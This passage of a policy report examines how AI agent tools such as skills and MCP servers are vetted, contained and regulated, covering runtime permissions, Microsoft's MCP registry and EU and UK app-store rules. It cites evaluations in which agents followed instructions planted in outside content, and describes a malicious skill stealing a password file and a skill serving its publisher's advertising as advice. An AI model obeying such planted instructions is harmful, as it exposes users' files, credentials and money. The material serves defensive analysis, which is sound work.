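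Someone has to decide what each task needs, which is difficult because agents are useful partly for working out how to do a task themselves. Errico and colleagues point out that nobody can list beforehand exactly which tools an agent will use, since people expect it to try another approach when the first one fails. If the calendar entry is missing, an unrestricted agent might find the attendee list in the user's email, while a tightly restricted one would have to stop and ask.

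Liu's results give some idea of how much runtime controls interfere with ordinary tasks. Each permission matched an action in the task's reference solution, such as creating an event with a certain title and date. In a follow-up with three other models and no attack, agents completed 68 of 69 tasks without controls, 60 of 68 with the gateway and 59 of 67 with the central program. Almost all the refused actions differed from the reference solution, but a different meeting title may be just as good, and real users have no reference solution from which to set permissions.

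An agent can also narrow its own choices by writing a complete plan before it reads anything from outside. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that agents working this way followed planted instructions in 79% of attacks, compared with 91% for agents that chose each step as they went. They tested 2025 models, including GPT-5, with no other defences, and noted that agents with a fixed plan may cope less well with surprises.

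More recent models seem much harder to mislead. In a July 2026 evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an average of 0.09% of attacks worked on Anthropic's latest models with prompts turned off, and none worked in auto mode. However, those attacks planted instructions in outside content, and a model has more reason to trust the instructions in a skill, because the user chose to install it.

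Tight limits also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because the user has to configure each new capability. Many users avoid that work by loosening the limits. By June 2026, nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that approved some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

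Even tight restrictions on money-radar's access would not have made its advice impartial, because the skill only needed to fetch a list from its publisher's website and answer the user's question. Blocking that website would have worked, but someone would first have had to read the skill and recognise that the list was advertising.

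## Who is responsible for a harmful tool, and what do the rules require?

Reading a skill closely takes time, and the marketplace that would pay for that time usually doesn't lose money when a harmful skill gets through. Suppose an extra reviewer would cost a marketplace $100,000 a year and prevent $1 million in thefts from its users. The marketplace would benefit only if those thefts would have driven customers away or forced it to give refunds.

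Some stores also earn money from what developers sell. According to Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union*, Apple takes up to 26% of purchases made through its payment system there, so it earns money from a fraudulent subscription until somebody notices and gets a refund. It charges only 5% on sales in apps from outside its store, which gives it a reason to keep sales in its own store and to emphasise the dangers of other sources, even if those dangers are real. A store owner could also use review to delay or reject a competitor's app.

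Permission prompts leave the decision to the user, who then tends to get the blame. If a plugin steals her files, the maker of the agent program can point out that she approved its access. But most of the professional testers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous command, so it seems unfair to hold an ordinary user responsible for the same mistake.

### What European rules cover

This table shows how the main European rules apply to review, runtime limits and recall as of December 2026.

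| Rule | Status | Review | Runtime limits | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Markets Act | in force for the largest platforms | restricts the checks they can impose on apps from elsewhere | allows measures that protect the operating system | no duty |
| EU Digital Services Act | in force | requires identity checks on traders | no duty | requires action once a platform knows of illegal content |
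| EU Cyber Resilience Act | reporting duties in force, most others from December 2027 | makes manufacturers responsible for their own products | some security requirements from 2027 | requires reports that can lead to a faster response |
| UK code of practice for app stores | voluntary | asks stores to vet apps and updates | asks developers not to request unneeded permissions | asks for removal within 48 hours and notice to users |

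The European Union's Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", large companies that the European Commission has designated, including Apple and Google. A gatekeeper must let people install apps and app stores from other companies. It may act to stop these from endangering the device or its operating system, but only if its measures are "strictly necessary and proportionate" and it justifies them.

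A second exception covers measures that help users protect their own security, but only in settings "other than default settings". Read literally, this lets a gatekeeper offer extra protection against other companies' apps but not turn it on by default. The distinction matters for fraud because an app like the fake Ledger Live doesn't endanger the operating system, so the first exception doesn't obviously cover a check designed to catch it.

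*Balancing security and contestability in the DMA* (Meyers, 2024) argues that security is not a "trump card" under the Digital Markets Act, and that Apple and Google must weigh a measure's security benefits against its effect on competition.

### Apple's reduced review

Apple still checks every iPhone app that Europeans install from a rival store or a developer's website. It calls this check notarization, the same name it uses for its scan of Mac apps, but the iPhone version includes human review. Apple checks that an app works, contains no known malware, describes its developer and functions accurately, and doesn't collect private data without the user's knowledge. Apps in Apple's own store must also follow its rules on content and commerce.

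The reduced review therefore keeps many of the checks that matter most for security. When someone installs an app from outside the App Store, the iPhone shows a description based on what the developer submitted to Apple. This partly answers Apple's argument in the Kent case that a developer could show reviewers one description and customers another. Apple can also stop an installed app from opening if it turns out to contain known malware, so recall doesn't depend on the rival store.

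Critics object that Apple still decides what people can install. ARTICLE 19's *Complaint against Apple* (2025) argues that Apple's restrictions are neither strictly necessary nor proportionate. FSFE (2025), a European group that campaigns for free software, calls notarization of mobile apps illegal. By contrast, Apple's *Update on apps distributed in the European Union* warns that the Act's changes weaken the company's ability to detect and act against malicious apps.

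A check for known malware seems fairly easy to justify as protection for the device. It is harder to justify a rule that only Apple may run the check, because another qualified reviewer could do the same work.

### Removing and reporting harmful tools

The EU's Digital Services Act protects a platform from liability for illegal content it hosts but doesn't know about. Once it knows, it must act quickly to keep that protection. Governments can't require platforms to monitor everything they host, but a platform doesn't lose its protection just because it searches for illegal content voluntarily; otherwise, a store might reduce its legal risk by not searching.

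The Act also requires marketplaces where consumers buy from businesses to collect each seller's name, contact details and proof of identity, and to try to check them. A marketplace that learns a seller offered an illegal product or service must notify consumers who bought it in the previous six months, if it has their contact details. Small companies are exempt from these two duties.

The Cyber Resilience Act puts its reporting duties on manufacturers. Since September 11, 2026, they have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the deadlines:

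- an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem
- a full notification within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days of a fix for an exploited flaw, or within a month for a severe incident.

The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) notes that the reporting duties also cover products already on the market.

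A developer who writes malware won't report it, so the reporting duties are more useful when an attacker hijacks an honest company's tool, as in the Cyberhaven case. The duties cover such attacks because severe incidents include introducing malicious code into a product, according to TechTarget. An early warning could help other companies look for the same attack, but 24 hours is a long time for a popular package, given that the LiteLLM attack lasted less than three hours.

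The UK government's *Code of practice for app store operators and app developers (updated)* (2023) is the only one of these texts that deals directly with how a store should vet apps. It asks stores to:

- check the security of apps and updates before approving them
- remove an app within 48 hours of verifying that it is clearly malicious
- consider checking the same developer's other apps
- notify users within 30 days when an app they have is no longer available, with instructions for removing it.

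These measures address failures that have happened. Google, for instance, left hundreds of browser extensions in its store after removing others by the same developer for malware. But the 48 hours begin only once the store has verified the malware, so a store that investigates a report slowly can still meet the deadline.

Under the code, developers should also make an app's main function work even if the user refuses optional permissions, so that users lose less by refusing.

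But stores can ignore the code. Respondents to a UK government consultation broadly supported exploring how to give it legal force, according to SCL's *UK government announces new rules for apps to boost consumer security* (2022). The government promised to review the code at least every two years, but its *App security and privacy* page still points to the version from October 2023.

### Android developer verification

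Android developer verification is a Google policy rather than a law. It controls who can distribute apps but doesn't restrict what the apps do. According to Nextcloud, which makes open-source software, a developer must pay a fee, accept Google's terms, provide government identification, prove control of the key used to sign the apps, and list each app's identifier. The phone then checks whether an app is registered before installing it in the normal way.

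Google opened registration to all developers in March 2026 and began adding the service that performs the check to most Android devices in June. In September, the rule took effect in four countries for seven app stores, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store. The worldwide rollout will start with the same seven stores in January 2027 and extend to every source of apps over several months, according to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026).

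Google expects verification to stop people from returning under another name after they are caught. Registered apps already account for over 99% of Android installations worldwide, so most users may never notice the rule. That figure doesn't show how many of the remaining installations are malicious, or how many come from small developers who will lose their users.

Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rule, argues that requiring identification doesn't make code any safer. It points out that malware authors can register, while dissidents and independent developers often can't. Earlier cases support the argument about safety. Apple's notarization ties Mac apps to developer accounts, but that didn't stop the makers of Shlayer from starting again. Identity checks don't help with hijacked apps either.

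Still, verification could make starting again slower and more expensive, particularly for criminals who publish hundreds of apps. Google has not yet published figures showing whether this has happened in the first four countries.

The rule has exceptions, so the campaign's warning that there is no opt-out is too strong. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices, a limit Google raised from 20, without paying a fee or showing identification. Experienced users can still sideload unregistered apps, either from a computer or on the phone itself. However, the campaign counts nine steps in the on-phone method and notes that Google could change it without updating Android.

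More than 30 organisations signed an open letter against the rule. One of them, the digital rights group EFF, worries that registration could help Google keep its app store monopoly. Google would know who develops apps for rival stores and could refuse to register them. An independent body could verify developers instead, which would give Google less power over its competitors while keeping most of the security benefit.

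### How far the rules reach agent tools

None of these rules was written with skills or MCP servers in mind. The Digital Markets Act defines a software application as any digital product or service that runs on an operating system, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)842*. A local MCP server seems to fit this definition, but a skill that contains only text might not. The distinction makes little difference for now, because the Act binds only designated gatekeepers and most skill marketplaces are far too small to qualify.

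The Act does reach agents through another provision, which requires gatekeepers to give other companies the same access to an operating system's features as their own services have. The provision also covers virtual assistants. EPICENTER, a think tank, criticised how the Commission was applying it to Android in *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026). It argued that opening the system's deepest features to outside AI services conflicts with the Cyber Resilience Act's principle of minimum necessary access, and that the Commission had no way to revise access as chat assistants turned into agents.

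A rule can avoid this conflict by giving Google's agent and a rival's agent equal access while keeping both within tight limits. But EPICENTER is right that access appropriate for a program that answers questions may be too much for one that acts without supervision.

The Digital Services Act's duty to act on known illegal content can apply to a marketplace that stores skills, such as ClawHub. The Act's identity checks probably don't cover hobbyists who give skills away. The Cyber Resilience Act mainly covers commercial products, so it likely excludes many free skills too.

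The UK code defines an app store as a digital marketplace from which users download apps. It doesn't mention agents, but a skill marketplace could follow most of it. If ClawHub had followed the code, it would have removed the malicious omnicogg skill within 48 hours of confirming JFrog's report.

Official advice on agents has mostly been about runtime limits. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that prompt injection may never be completely preventable, and advised developers to limit what a misled model can do. In January 2026, the US standards institute NIST asked the public for evidence on securing AI agents.

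### Microsoft's registry for agent tools

Microsoft has gone further than these rules by combining entry conditions with isolation. Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) announced a registry of MCP servers in Windows with five conditions for joining. The developer must sign the server's code, give the package a verifiable identity, have the server's exposed functions tested for security and declare the privileges the server needs. The server also can't change the descriptions of its functions while running.

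The last two conditions address weaknesses in other agent marketplaces. Agent Plugins 1.0, a format that Microsoft helped write, has no standard field for the access a plugin needs. A fixed description should stop a server from showing a reviewer one set of instructions and an agent another, but the server can still return malicious text when the agent uses it.

By default, Windows runs registered servers in a separate session under their own user account. If the note-taking plugin's local server is registered, it can't open the user's files, stored credentials or other programs, so its attempt to steal the password file fails. But it needs the user's notes, so it requests access to their folder, and Windows prompts her to approve.

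But her approval applies to the agent program, not just to this server. Microsoft warns that every other server the program uses can then read the same files. Contained servers can also reach the internet, so a weather server with no reason to see her notes could send a copy elsewhere. AgentBound avoids this by isolating each server separately.

Windows can't yet isolate servers packaged as MCP bundles, a common format, and users have to turn on a setting that reduces their protection to run them. Microsoft says the registry also supports remote servers, but isolation on the user's computer can't control what a remote server does with the data it receives. The registry's documentation still describes it as a prerelease product that could change substantially.

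Microsoft is also building limits for whole agents. Its *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced execution containers, in which developers specify the files and network addresses an agent can reach and Windows enforces those limits. GitHub Copilot's command-line agent uses them, and so does OpenClaw on Windows, which previously had little containment. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reports that the containers became generally available in October. They could reduce harm from skills as well as MCP servers, because a skill acts through the agent.

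### The market, liability or required defaults

One option is to leave both review and runtime limits to the market. People prefer stores they trust, and developers want to benefit from that trust. CIPL (2025), a think tank, notes that even the developer of an app in a rival store wanted to present it as "Apple approved" after it passed notarization, although Apple did not approve of it. Companies such as GitHub and ClawHub have also improved their protections without being legally required to.

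But these improvements followed serious attacks, and the delay harmed the victims. Customers also can't reward the safest store, because they can't identify it from the stores' yearly totals. A law could at least require stores to publish how long each harmful tool was available and how many people installed it.

Another option is to make stores pay for harm they could reasonably have prevented. This would give them a direct reason to hire the extra reviewer, and it would put the cost on the store, which can compare a new tool with all the others when a user can't. For instance, the victims of the fake Ledger Live app could argue that Apple failed to apply its own rule about who may publish cryptocurrency apps.

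But small marketplaces might not survive this liability, because one successful claim could cost more than a volunteer project has. Large stores could afford to pay claims but might reject unknown developers to reduce their risk. Apple could also argue that it can't be responsible for apps unless it controls how people get them, an argument that would strengthen the monopoly European regulators are trying to weaken.

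A narrower rule would make a store liable only if it ignored a credible report. That seems much fairer to volunteers, who would have to respond to reports but not read every file. It would have covered omnicogg, but it would do little for people harmed before anyone reports a tool.

Lawmakers could instead require platforms to run third-party tools with limited access by default. Phones already do this for millions of apps, and Microsoft's registry suggests it is feasible for agent tools on a desktop. This rule would protect people even from tools that no marketplace has reviewed, and no one would have to judge a developer's intentions.

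However, a useful agent often needs broad access, and people remove limits that get in their way, as many Claude Code users have done. A law could forbid this, but it would take away users' control over their own computers. Independent developers make much the same complaint about Android. If users can still switch the limits off, the default mainly protects those who leave it alone. Most people who aren't programmers probably do, and they are also the least able to judge a skill for themselves.
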